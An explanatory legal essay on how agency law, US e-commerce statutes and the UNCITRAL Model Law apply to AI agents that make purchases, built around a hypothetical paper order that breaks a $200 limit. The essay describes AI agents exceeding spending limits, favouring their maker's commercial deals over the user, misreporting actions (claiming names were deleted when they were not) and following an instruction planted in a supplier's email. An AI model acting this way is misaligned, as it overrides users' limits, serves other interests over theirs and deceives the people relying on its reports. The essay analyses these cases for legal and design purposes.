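Suppose Maya gives the paper order to Tom, the freelance buyer, in the same words she used with her assistant. For now, we leave her employer aside and treat Maya as the principal. Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, Tom becomes her legal agent once she shows that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so he must put her interests ahead of his own in everything connected with the job.

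Tom has actual authority to do something if, when he does it, he "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent," that Maya wants him to (§ 2.01). A manifestation is anything a person says or does that shows what they want. Tom must actually believe Maya wants him to act, so he has no authority to sign a contract he knows she wouldn't want, even if her words could be read to allow it. His belief must also be reasonable, so an honest but unreasonable reading of her message doesn't give him authority.

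Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, prints the rule on how far actual authority extends (§ 2.02). The authority covers what the principal asked for, expressly or by implication, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned fuel. Lawyers call this implied authority, and it is part of actual authority.

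The rule also covers how to read the instruction. If Tom knows what Maya means by a word, he must follow that meaning. For example, if he knows that by "paper" she always means the company's letterhead, he should order letterhead. If he doesn't know what she means, he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his duty to her.

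Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate how much discretion this leaves. A manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant can send it for $75, $100 or $150 and chooses the $150 service. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the manager stressed the urgency and didn't mention cost. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add a $100 limit to the example. The assistant could then use a $95 service, but an assistant who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50.

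Authority to make a purchase doesn't extend to every term the seller puts in the contract. In one of Open Casebook's examples, a legal agent buying books finds a clause that requires the buyer to arbitrate unrelated injury claims against the seller, and the agent has no authority to accept it. The example follows a real case, in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority.

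A 12-month term is more closely connected to buying paper than an arbitration clause is to buying books, so the two cases are only partly comparable. Tom doesn't need the comparison to rule out the $9,600 contract, because the price alone does that. A 12-month contract for $180 would be harder, because he would have to decide whether "reorder paper" could reasonably include a year's commitment.

### A belief that software may not have

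It is hard to apply a test based on belief to an AI agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of what it believed. They cite experiments in which features such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples swayed a model's answers, but the model never mentioned those features and gave a plausible reason instead. So if Maya's assistant wrote "Maya would prefer the annual price" before accepting the contract, that sentence would be weak evidence of why it accepted.

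An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, points out that the same prompt can also lead to different actions on different days. If the assistant would place a single order on Monday and sign a year's contract on Tuesday, it is unclear which action shows what it believed Maya wanted.

One solution is to keep the requirement of reasonableness without requiring the agent to hold a belief. A court could consider whether a human assistant with the same message and information could reasonably have thought that Maya wanted the contract. This test gives a clear answer for the $9,600 purchase, and the court doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent can have beliefs. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, discusses a similar approach to lawbreaking, under which an AI agent has violated the law if a human who took the same action would have.

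But the court would still have to decide what information the imaginary human has. Under § 2.02, a reasonable reading takes account of circumstances that the legal agent has notice of. Suppose Maya's mailbox still contains a three-year-old email telling a colleague that the company never signs contracts longer than six months. A human assistant could hardly be expected to know about it, but software with access to the mailbox could find it in seconds. Treating the AI agent as having notice of everything it can search would make its authority narrower than a person's and much harder to predict.

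Another solution is to look only at the user. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects disputes to depend on whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized the conduct. The evidence would be the user's commands and settings, and what the user had let the agent do before. This avoids asking what the software believed, but someone still has to interpret the commands.

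Riedl and Desai see a counterpart to implied authority in how developers train AI models, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at inferring what the user left out. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, explains why such inferences are difficult. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing a stated goal will often push to an extreme whatever the user forgot to mention. For example, an assistant that looks only at price will choose the cheapest paper per sheet even if it comes with the longest contract.

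Cheong and colleagues conclude that a standard for assessing a person's judgment becomes "a design specification" when software does the job. Somebody has to anticipate the situation and tell the software what to do. Better training should prevent some bad purchases, but a court ruling on a purchase already made will need something like the imaginary human assistant.

### Whether a program can be a legal agent

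All of this assumes that the test applies to software, which the American Law Institute rejects in its own commentary. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the comment on § 1.04, under which a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. Only a person can be either, and in law a person is someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. This includes companies but not animals or objects. The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011) states the same rule in a textbook on agency law, even for a program that serves as an intermediary.

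*Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) describes an illustration from the Restatement in which a parent allows a child to shop online. The child can make a purchase that binds the parent, but the computer the child uses is not the parent's legal agent, "because it is not a person".

The scholars Chopra and White argue the opposite, using the example of children. As Seng and Tan summarise their position, a child can bind a parent without being able to make a binding contract personally, so a legal agent needs very little legal capacity. Software also exercises discretion, since it may make a choice that its user would not have made. Chopra and White conclude that software already works much as a legal agent does.

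Seng and Tan reply that even a child must understand enough to agree to the role and to carry out the act. They also consider companies a poor precedent, because companies act through people. Seng and Tan would treat whatever the software does as the user's own act, which they think is enough to resolve disputes over contracts and injuries.

Part of their case, that the AI systems of 2021 had no true autonomy, is now dated. Powell had already objected that the Restatement's commentary covered only programs that follow fixed internal rules, and noted that it classes programs as instruments only "at present". Powell would recognise systems that can cope with unexpected situations as persons for the purposes of agency law. If the law does not do so, someone could set up a limited liability company with no human members and put the software in control of it, though state legislatures could easily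 prevent this.

The personhood objection doesn't depend on how capable the software is. Maya's assistant may be better than Tom at buying paper, but it has no money to compensate her and no legal duty to do so. Personhood would help Maya only if Powell's proposal gave the assistant both. A court could depart from the Restatement's comment, but for now the comment is the natural starting point in the United States.

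### How far the comparison helps

Desai and Riedl agree that software can't be a legal agent, because it can't consent to the relationship. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of problems that engineers should solve. The threat of having to pay damages discourages a human buyer from overspending. That threat doesn't deter software, but the systems it has to go through can reject the order.

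Riedl and Desai's best argument for the comparison concerns loyalty, which a spending limit can't enforce. They imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the AI agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Agency law gives engineers a reason to look for this problem, which ordinary tests of whether the AI agent completed the task would miss.

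Cheong and colleagues think the comparison hides too much. Agency law assumes one principal who controls one legal agent, or a chain of such pairs. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product around it, and the user. The user can't see or change most of what the others did. The threat of liability also deters only someone with money, a reputation or freedom to lose.

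The two sides disagree most directly about reporting back to the user. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl argue that developers can require software to inform its user, and that software, unlike a person, has little room to disobey. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in the session's memory. Desai and Riedl are right about conventional code, which can send Maya a copy of every order without the model being able to prevent it. Cheong and colleagues are right about the model's own account of what it did, which is much less reliable.

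Kolt, too, uses agency law mainly to identify problems. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a reviewer of his article questions even that use, wondering whether "loyalty" is the right word for software or whether it would be clearer to speak of sloppy prompts and bad programming. Those plainer words seem sufficient for Maya's contract, but they are less suitable for the $450 purchase, where the program did exactly what its maker intended.

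The company that provides the AI agent may still be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a fictional literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent and is responsible for what its software does. If a firm had agreed to buy paper for Maya and used an AI agent to do it, she could hold the firm to her $200 limit. But most providers of AI assistants make no such promise. They can also narrow their duties by contract, and Google, as mentioned earlier, tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does.

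### Two readings of Maya's orders

The classification changes what Maya's company can argue. For the rest of this example, the company is the principal again and Maya is its legal agent. She may approve up to $10,000, but not contracts longer than six months.

Suppose first that a court treats her assistant as if it were a legal agent. Nobody could reasonably read "at most $200" as permission to spend $9,600, so the assistant exceeded its authority. The seller would have to rely on something else, such as apparent authority or ratification (the company's later approval of the deal), which the next section covers. If Tom had signed the contract, the company could also claim its losses from him for breaching his duty to stay within his authority (§ 8.09), but it can't claim anything from the assistant.

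The purchasing AI agent complicates this reading because, if the assistant left out the $200 limit, the purchasing agent may have interpreted the message it received reasonably. Maya could reply that authority depends on what the principal communicated, and that she did communicate the limit. The seller could answer that she chose the assistant as her messenger and should bear the risk of what it left out. Both arguments have some force, and a record of the message between the two AI agents would be important evidence.

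If the assistant is instead a tool, it has no authority to exceed, and the order is Maya's own act, as if she had clicked the button herself. Her authority is then the one that matters, and she also lacked actual authority to make this contract for the company, because company policy forbade it. The company can therefore make the same objection to the $9,600 contract on either reading, but for different reasons.

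The six-month contract for $4,800 from the first section comes out differently:

| Order | Assistant treated as a legal agent | Assistant treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| $180 of paper, delivered once | within authority | Maya's act, within her authority |
| six-month contract for $4,800 | outside authority, because it exceeds $200 | Maya's act, within her authority |
| 12-month contract for $9,600 | outside authority, because it exceeds $200 and breaks the policy | Maya's act, outside her authority because it breaks the policy |

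On the tool reading, the company has to pay for the six-month contract, although Maya asked for no more than $200 of paper. In the last row, the reading also means that Maya broke company policy, through a contract she had never heard of. Nor does it fit § 2.01 well, since that test depends on what Maya believed at the time of the purchase, and she didn't know the purchase was happening.

Whether courts treat an AI agent as a tool or like a legal agent matters most for someone shopping at home, with no employer's policy to rely on. If the AI agent is a tool, the contract binds the shopper unless another rule, such as the law on mistakes, releases them. If courts treat it like a legal agent, the shopper can argue that it went beyond what they allowed.

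Companies have argued for whichever label suits them, since calling software more than a tool can help either side. *Agentic Commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compares two cases. In the first, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. In the second, the company Quoine also argued that software was more than a tool, but it did so to tie the software's user more closely to it, by having the software's knowledge count as the user's.

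A court that calls an AI agent a tool still has to decide who was using it. If a supplier's email contains a planted instruction, the assistant might obey it and order 500 boxes of paper. Maya started the assistant, but the supplier gave it the instruction, so "the persons who use them" could describe either. The agency test is more helpful here, because no reasonable assistant would take an instruction in a supplier's email as Maya's own wish. A court could use that reasoning without accepting that the assistant is a legal agent.

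The word "tool" also has different consequences in different areas of law. The Ninth Circuit has used it in a dispute over website access, which a later section covers. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. That reading would make it harder to excuse harm by saying the assistant acted on its own, but it doesn't settle whether Maya agreed to buy a year's paper.

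### "Handle my inbox"

The instruction "handle my inbox" has no natural end, unlike a request to buy paper. Implied authority covers what the principal's objective requires, so a vaguer objective authorizes more acts. A human assistant given this instruction could reasonably sort the messages, answer routine questions and decline meetings that clash with others. Few people would think it allowed the assistant to delete ten years of old email or accept an offer to settle a lawsuit.

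Many messages fall between these extremes, such as a reminder to renew a $40 subscription or a request to confirm a supplier's new prices. Whether Maya has authorized the agent to act on them depends on facts outside her instruction, such as her job, how she has dealt with similar messages, and how much harm a wrong guess would do. An AI agent that has just started working for her may know none of these facts.

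The Restatement's commentary puts the risk of such guesses on the person who gave the broad instruction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that when a principal gives a legal agent wide discretion, the agent's reasonable acts bind the principal, even if the principal later regrets granting it. If Maya's human assistant renewed the subscription, Maya probably couldn't refuse to pay just because she had meant to cancel it. The same approach would make her responsible for an AI agent's reasonable guesses, but not its unreasonable ones.

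Implied authority can also grow without any new instruction. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that it might arise when a user has repeatedly let an AI agent do a certain kind of task without intervening. A human assistant who has renewed five subscriptions in plain view can fairly take the employer's silence as approval. But an AI agent may send dozens of replies a day, and Maya may never have looked at them. If she didn't know about the replies, her silence is weak evidence that she approved of them. The argument for implied authority would be much stronger if there were evidence that she had opened the AI agent's reports.

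Events can reduce authority in the same way, since it ends when circumstances should lead the legal agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree (§ 3.09). Riedl and Desai give the example of an AI agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. The agent has to weigh paying a much higher price against coming back without a staple food. They also cite a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A human shopper would probably have phoned to ask. An AI agent can send a message just as easily, but only if it recognises that the price is unusual enough to matter.

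### What written limits change

An express limit removes the need to guess about whatever it covers. An assistant told to spend "at most $200" has no implied authority to spend $250, even if the more expensive paper is clearly better value. The exact words matter, because "try to keep it around $200" sets a target, which a reasonable assistant could take to allow $210.

A price limit doesn't settle most other questions about what the agent may buy or how. *The Authority Problem*, an analysis by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, considers a user who authorizes up to $500 for office supplies. The record of that permission doesn't show whether the agent may change brands, use an unfamiliar shop, pay for faster delivery or accept a subscription that comes with the goods. If Maya had added "one delivery, no continuing contract", she would have excluded all the 12-month contracts, including the one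 for $180.

Software settings are harder to interpret than messages. Frankfurt Kurnit counts settings and permission switches as possible evidence of express authority. If they were the only evidence, an account's $10,000 approval limit would suggest that Maya had authorized any purchase up to that amount. FBT Gibbons is more cautious, arguing that a record of technical permissions can resolve only some questions about legal authority.

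The second view fits § 2.02 better, because a reasonable assistant reads each instruction in context. Maya's account limit covers everything she might ever buy, while her message is about this order, so the message should prevail. The setting would matter more if she had turned it on for the assistant and given it no instructions. Likewise, the PocketOS token's power to delete a database doesn't show that Crane wanted anyone to use it for that.

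*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on Australian law, favours documenting authority in advance. Australian courts can also infer authority from someone's position, from custom, or from what an express instruction reasonably involves, and the paper presents documentation as a way to address many of the problems that arise when they have to do so. Documentation should help with predictable limits, such as amounts and contract lengths. But the Restatement's commentary points out that even someone with detailed instructions has to decide what to do when the time comes, so no document will remove the need for interpretation.

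Longer instructions also have a drawback specific to AI agents, which may overlook some of them. Cheong and colleagues cite tests from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models missed more instructions as the constraints became more complex, and followed them much less reliably when working as AI agents. Newer models may do better. But if Maya adds ten rules to her message and the assistant overlooks two, those two make more of its actions unauthorized without preventing them. She would have a better argument that a bad purchase was unauthorized, though not necessarily against a seller who never saw the rules.

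## Apparent authority: what outsiders may rely on

The seller of the paper never saw Maya's $200 limit or her company's six-month rule. Agency law doesn't require sellers to guess at private limits like these, and protects them mainly through apparent authority.

Apparent authority exists under § 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement when an outsider "reasonably believes the actor has authority to act on behalf of the principal" and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a short teaching text, contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on the legal agent's belief.

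Suppose the company introduces Tom, the freelance buyer, to the seller as "our buyer" and privately tells him to spend no more than $200. If he signs a $9,600 contract, the company probably has to honour it, because its introduction gave the seller good reason to believe he was authorised to sign.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the company dismisses Tom, his apparent authority continues until the seller can no longer reasonably believe that he has actual authority (§ 3.11). A company that cancels an AI agent's token should therefore also tell any supplier that has been accepting the agent's orders.

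### Why an AI agent can't vouch for itself

Suppose the purchasing AI agent writes to the seller, "I am authorized to sign contracts for up to $10,000." That message alone creates no apparent authority, because the seller's belief would come from the AI agent and not from the company. The same would be true if Tom sent the message. Otherwise, any impostor could acquire authority by claiming to have it.

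The message would be stronger evidence of authority if the company had told the seller to expect orders from this AI agent. A credential that the company issued for sellers to check could have the same effect if it described the purchase. Maya's delegation token is much weaker evidence, because the login system made it for the purchasing system and its scope, "orders", gives no price or contract length.

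A principal can also communicate by giving someone a job. *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority* (Crespi, 2005) discusses legal agents whose principals have given them less authority than their position usually carries. The previous Restatement, from 1958, put such cases in a separate category called inherent authority. The current one relies instead on broader rules of apparent authority and estoppel. Crespi supported the change but feared that courts might still bind employers to contracts as widely as they hold them liable for employees' accidents.

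This way of communicating authority works less well for AI agents. A paper supplier knows roughly what a purchasing manager can sign, but no settled custom establishes what an AI "purchasing agent" can sign, so the supplier can infer very little from that label.

### Whether handing over a login is a sign of authority

A principal can show authority through conduct, and issuing a credential could reasonably count as such conduct. The company opened Maya's account, set its limit at $10,000 and let it send orders to sellers. Only the company could have added a check on contract length. If it chose not to, it seems unfair to make the seller bear the loss.

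The argument against apparent authority is that Maya gave the assistant her password in private. The seller saw only a valid login, which would have looked the same if a thief had stolen the password. If every use of a valid password counted as a sign from its owner that the user had authority, the owner would also be bound by a thief's orders.

FBT Gibbons distinguishes between signals that may suggest to a seller that the session is genuine, that the payment method is valid, or that the user has delegated some category of action. None necessarily proves that the user authorized buying this product from this seller. The platform running the AI agent may also have chosen which signals the seller sees, which would make it harder to trace the seller's belief that the purchase was authorized back to the user.

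Even Wu, who argues in favour of AI agents, would not give them the user's full authority. Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the companies behind AI agents should presumptively inherit their users' right to enter a website, but only for the task the user delegated. The next section covers the dispute over website access.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two acts as one. The company opened an account that sellers could see in use, which can support a seller's belief about what Maya may buy. Maya then lent the account to software, but the seller didn't know this, so her act can't have led the seller to believe anything about the software.

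### When the seller thinks Maya is ordering

The seller of the paper thought Maya was placing the order, so it had no belief about an AI agent. The assistant therefore had no apparent authority of its own, however convincingly it impersonated her with her login.

The seller believed that Maya, who is a legal agent of the company, could buy paper for her employer, and it can trace that belief to the account the company gave her. To hold the company to the contract on this basis, the seller has to show that Maya appeared to have authority to place the order and that the order was her act. The case for apparent authority is fairly strong, since the price was below the account's limit and nothing revealed the six-month rule. Showing that the order was Maya's act is harder because she didn't know about it.

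If Maya were shopping for herself at home, no employer would be involved, and the only dispute would be whether the order was her act. In either case, the seller may need to rely on other rules.

Estoppel prevents someone from denying responsibility for a false impression. It fits impersonation better than apparent authority does because, under § 2.05, the seller must believe that the transaction was on the company's account but needn't believe anything about who or what placed the order.

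The company must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. H2O's *Estoppel* (2024) describes this failure as seeing the outsider rely on the belief and not stopping them. The seller must also have justifiably changed its position to its detriment, for example by shipping the paper or turning away another customer.

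The seller could argue that the company was careless to let staff connect AI agents to purchasing accounts without further checks. The seller's case would be stronger if a manager noticed the order on Monday and said nothing until the paper left the warehouse on Friday. But estoppel would fail if the company objected within an hour, before the seller had acted on the order. Apparent authority doesn't require the seller to have changed its position to its detriment, so it would be more useful to a seller who could prove it.

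**The rule on undisclosed principals** covers a legal agent who deals with an outsider without revealing that there is a principal. In the English case *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), the manager of a beerhouse bought cigars on credit, which the owners had forbidden. His name was over the door and the seller thought the business was his, but the court still made the owners pay.

Section 2.06 now prevents an undisclosed principal in such a case from relying on private instructions that give the legal agent less authority than the outsider would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal.

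The section doesn't apply directly to Maya's order, because the seller knew whose account it was and didn't know about the AI agent. Its reasoning still helps the seller, though. If private limits don't protect a company the seller has never heard of, it is hard to see why they should protect one whose account was used to place the order. The section could apply directly if a purchasing firm used AI agents to buy paper in its own name without revealing that it was buying for Maya's company.

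### Approving the contract afterwards

A company can also be bound by ratification, which means approving an unauthorized contract after it is made. DeMott, who led the drafting of the current Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as if the legal agent had had actual authority from the start. It doesn't matter what the seller believed when it took the order.

Suppose the paper arrives with an invoice for $800, marked as the first of twelve. If a manager who can approve year-long contracts reads the terms, keeps the paper and pays, the company has probably ratified the contract. Maya's approval shouldn't be enough to ratify it, because she has no authority to accept a 12-month term for the company.

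Accepting the paper without knowing about the term is much weaker evidence. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal who knows all the relevant events. An accounts clerk who sees only a bill for paper may pay it without making that decision. The company might still owe something for the paper it used without owing for the whole year.

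The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* summarises a case about an advertising text message that a marketing firm sent without permission. The plaintiff claimed that five other companies had ratified the firm's act. The court held that they couldn't have, because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be. An AI agent using Maya's login doesn't claim to be anyone's agent either, and under the Restatement's commentary it can't be one. A strict court could therefore decide that the company can't ratify the AI agent's act.

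The seller could avoid this problem by showing that the order was Maya's own act, done for the company. The ordinary rules of ratification would then apply. So this rule, like apparent authority, may depend on attribution, or treating an act done through software as the act of a particular person.

### The US statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

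Under § 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the sender. But a correct password creates no legal presumption that its owner sent the order, and the owner can respond with evidence of forgery.

Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their "electronic agent", the Act's term for a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a human reviewing them. Despite the name, the comment treats the program as a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

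Section 14 also allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines. Maya's company therefore can't avoid the contract merely because she didn't know about it.

The company's best reply is one of the comment's own examples, a computer whose owner programmed it to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters. Maya's AI agents, however, broke the one spending limit she gave. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but they foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

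The seller probably still has the better argument because of the general rule about tools. But even if the order counts as Maya's act, its legal effect under § 9 depends on the surrounding circumstances and other law. The seller would have to show that Maya had apparent authority to bind the company, or rely on one of the other rules.

The Act also has a rule on errors, which covers people's own mistakes better than their software's. Suppose Maya orders paper herself on the seller's automated website and types 1,000 boxes instead of 100. Under § 10, she can cancel if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the paper, and not have used or benefited from it.

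She loses this protection when her AI agent makes the mistake. The comment limits the rule to errors by individuals and leaves most software errors to the general law of mistake. Under that law, the outcome depends partly on whether the seller had reason to know about the mistake, and a $9,600 order for a year's office paper may not look unusual.

The company could have protected itself by agreeing with the seller on a procedure for detecting errors, such as having the seller call a named person before accepting any order above $5,000. If the company followed the procedure but the seller skipped a call that would have revealed the mistake, § 10 would let the company avoid the contract.

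Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, provided that what the software did is "legally attributable" to whoever the contract would bind. Maya's company therefore can't argue that a contract is invalid just because software made it. But it can still argue that the software's act was not its own, and the court has to decide that question under other law, such as § 9 or agency law.

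### The international rule on unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) finished its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed for attributing a system's actions applies first. If they have not agreed one, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide's factors for identifying this person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors could identify Maya, who gave the instruction, or her company, which would receive the paper. If they identify Maya, agency law still determines whether she bound the company.

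The article also bars courts from refusing attribution solely because the result was unexpected, a point the US Act leaves open. The company therefore could not disown the order just because the AI agents ignored the $200 limit.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, gives the company a possible defence. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the seller can't rely on an automated action if two things are true:

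- the company could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

Maya's company might satisfy the first condition, since the price was far above her limit. It would probably fail the second, because the seller saw what looked like an ordinary order. The defence therefore protects buyers mainly when something about the order should have warned the seller.

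The guide also applies Article 8 to interference by outsiders. If a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to order 500 boxes and the agent followed it, the supplier would know that the company did not expect the order. The supplier could not enforce the sale if the company also could not reasonably have expected the order.

Both articles let businesses agree on different rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms that build on this work. The May version was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

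### What the chatbot cases add

The best-known dispute about a company's own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case described earlier in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The Canadian tribunal did not base its award on apparent authority. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case is therefore better evidence that a company must pay for careless statements than that it must honour whatever its software offers.

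Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should use apparent authority to bind businesses to their chatbots' promises. The business chooses the software and puts it in an official customer service channel, while customers can't check which promises the business has authorized. This argument is strong when customers ask ordinary questions about prices or refunds.

The case for apparent authority is weaker in Hinojosa's main example. A customer of a small UK business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Having to work that hard for the discount gave the customer reason to doubt that the business wanted to give it.

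Other businesses have differed over whether to honour what their software offered. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices his company's software had quoted. These were business decisions, so they don't establish a legal rule.

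*Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent. But *Moffatt* remains the usual starting point. In October, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still began with it when discussing South African companies' position.

A seller dealing with a buyer's AI agent has a harder case than these customers. Maya's company never presented her assistant to the seller, while the airline put the chatbot on its own website for passengers to use. A passenger could therefore easily trace a belief about the chatbot's authority to the airline.

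### If the seller knows about the $200 limit

Now change one fact. Before accepting the order, the seller learns that an AI agent is buying for Maya and may spend at most $200. The results for the same $9,600 contract would probably be:

| Rule | Seller thinks Maya is ordering | Seller knows about the AI agent and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | binds the company if the order counts as Maya's act | fails, because the seller can't reasonably believe in authority for $9,600 |
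| Estoppel | possible if the company was careless and the seller has already acted on the order | fails, because the seller's reliance is not justified |
| Undisclosed principal | helps the seller only by analogy | no help, because the limit is no longer private |
| Ratification | requires informed approval by the company | the same |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | order probably attributable to Maya, with its effect left to other law | attribution unchanged, but the seller's knowledge supports a defence of mistake |
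| E-SIGN Act | removes only the objection that software formed the contract | the same |
| Model Law, Article 7 | attributes the order to the system's user | the same |
| Model Law, Article 8 | seller can probably rely on the order | seller can't rely on it if the company could not reasonably have expected it |

The warning can come from the AI agent itself. The agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have authority, but telling the seller that it has a $200 limit can make it unreasonable for the seller to believe it may spend more. The seller would then need to ask Maya or her company before accepting an order above $200.

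The warning doesn't protect the company against everything Maya left out. If the seller offers a 12-month contract for $180 in total, the price is within the only limit the seller knows about. The seller still has no reason to suspect that there is a six-month rule, so the company might be bound by a contract that its own policy forbids.

If the seller's sales system is automated, it is also unclear what the seller "knows". The $200 limit might arrive in a data field that the software skips and no employee reads. Under § 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a business can receive a record without anyone being aware of it, as long as the record reaches the right system in a form that system can process. Receiving a limit is not quite the same as knowing about it, but a seller that invites orders from AI agents and then ignores the limits they send will have trouble showing that its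 belief was reasonable.

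## When the user consents and the website refuses

The seller in the paper order would deal with anyone who held Maya's login, but some websites refuse all AI agents. Suppose Maya is shopping at home and asks her assistant to buy paper from an online shop whose terms ban AI agents. She has agreed to let the assistant use her account, but the shop issued that account and owns the computers that run it.

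In the United States, the main statute for such disputes is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1984. The Act originally protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. Congress extended it in 1996, and it now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes almost every website's servers. It is mainly a criminal statute, but a business that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can also sue. The leading decision on how the Act applies to AI agents is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, written by Judge Milan Smith in 2026.

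### Two questions under the Act

A business suing over information taken from its computers has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, and either had no authorization or exceeded it. When a person breaks into a system, it is clear who accessed it, so the dispute is usually about authorization. With an AI agent, it is harder to determine who accessed the computer, because the user, the software and the company that provides the software all played some part.

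In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. It held that the sergeant had not exceeded his authorization, because he was entitled to see that information, even for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy.

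The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the main case on access that a user consents to and a website objects to. Power ran a service that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. One of its promotions caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued.

The court accepted that Power could at first have taken its users' consent as permission to access Facebook's computers. After the letter, that consent was no longer enough, and Power was liable. The court compared this to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can ban that person even if the friend still consents. But the court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

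If *Power Ventures* applied directly to AI agents, a website could shut out any provider by sending it a letter. Amazon relied on the case for that purpose.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the process runs roughly like this:

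1. The browser requests a page from Amazon, as it would for a person, and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

In a brief that Mozilla and others joined, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, stressed that only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers determine what the browser does next.

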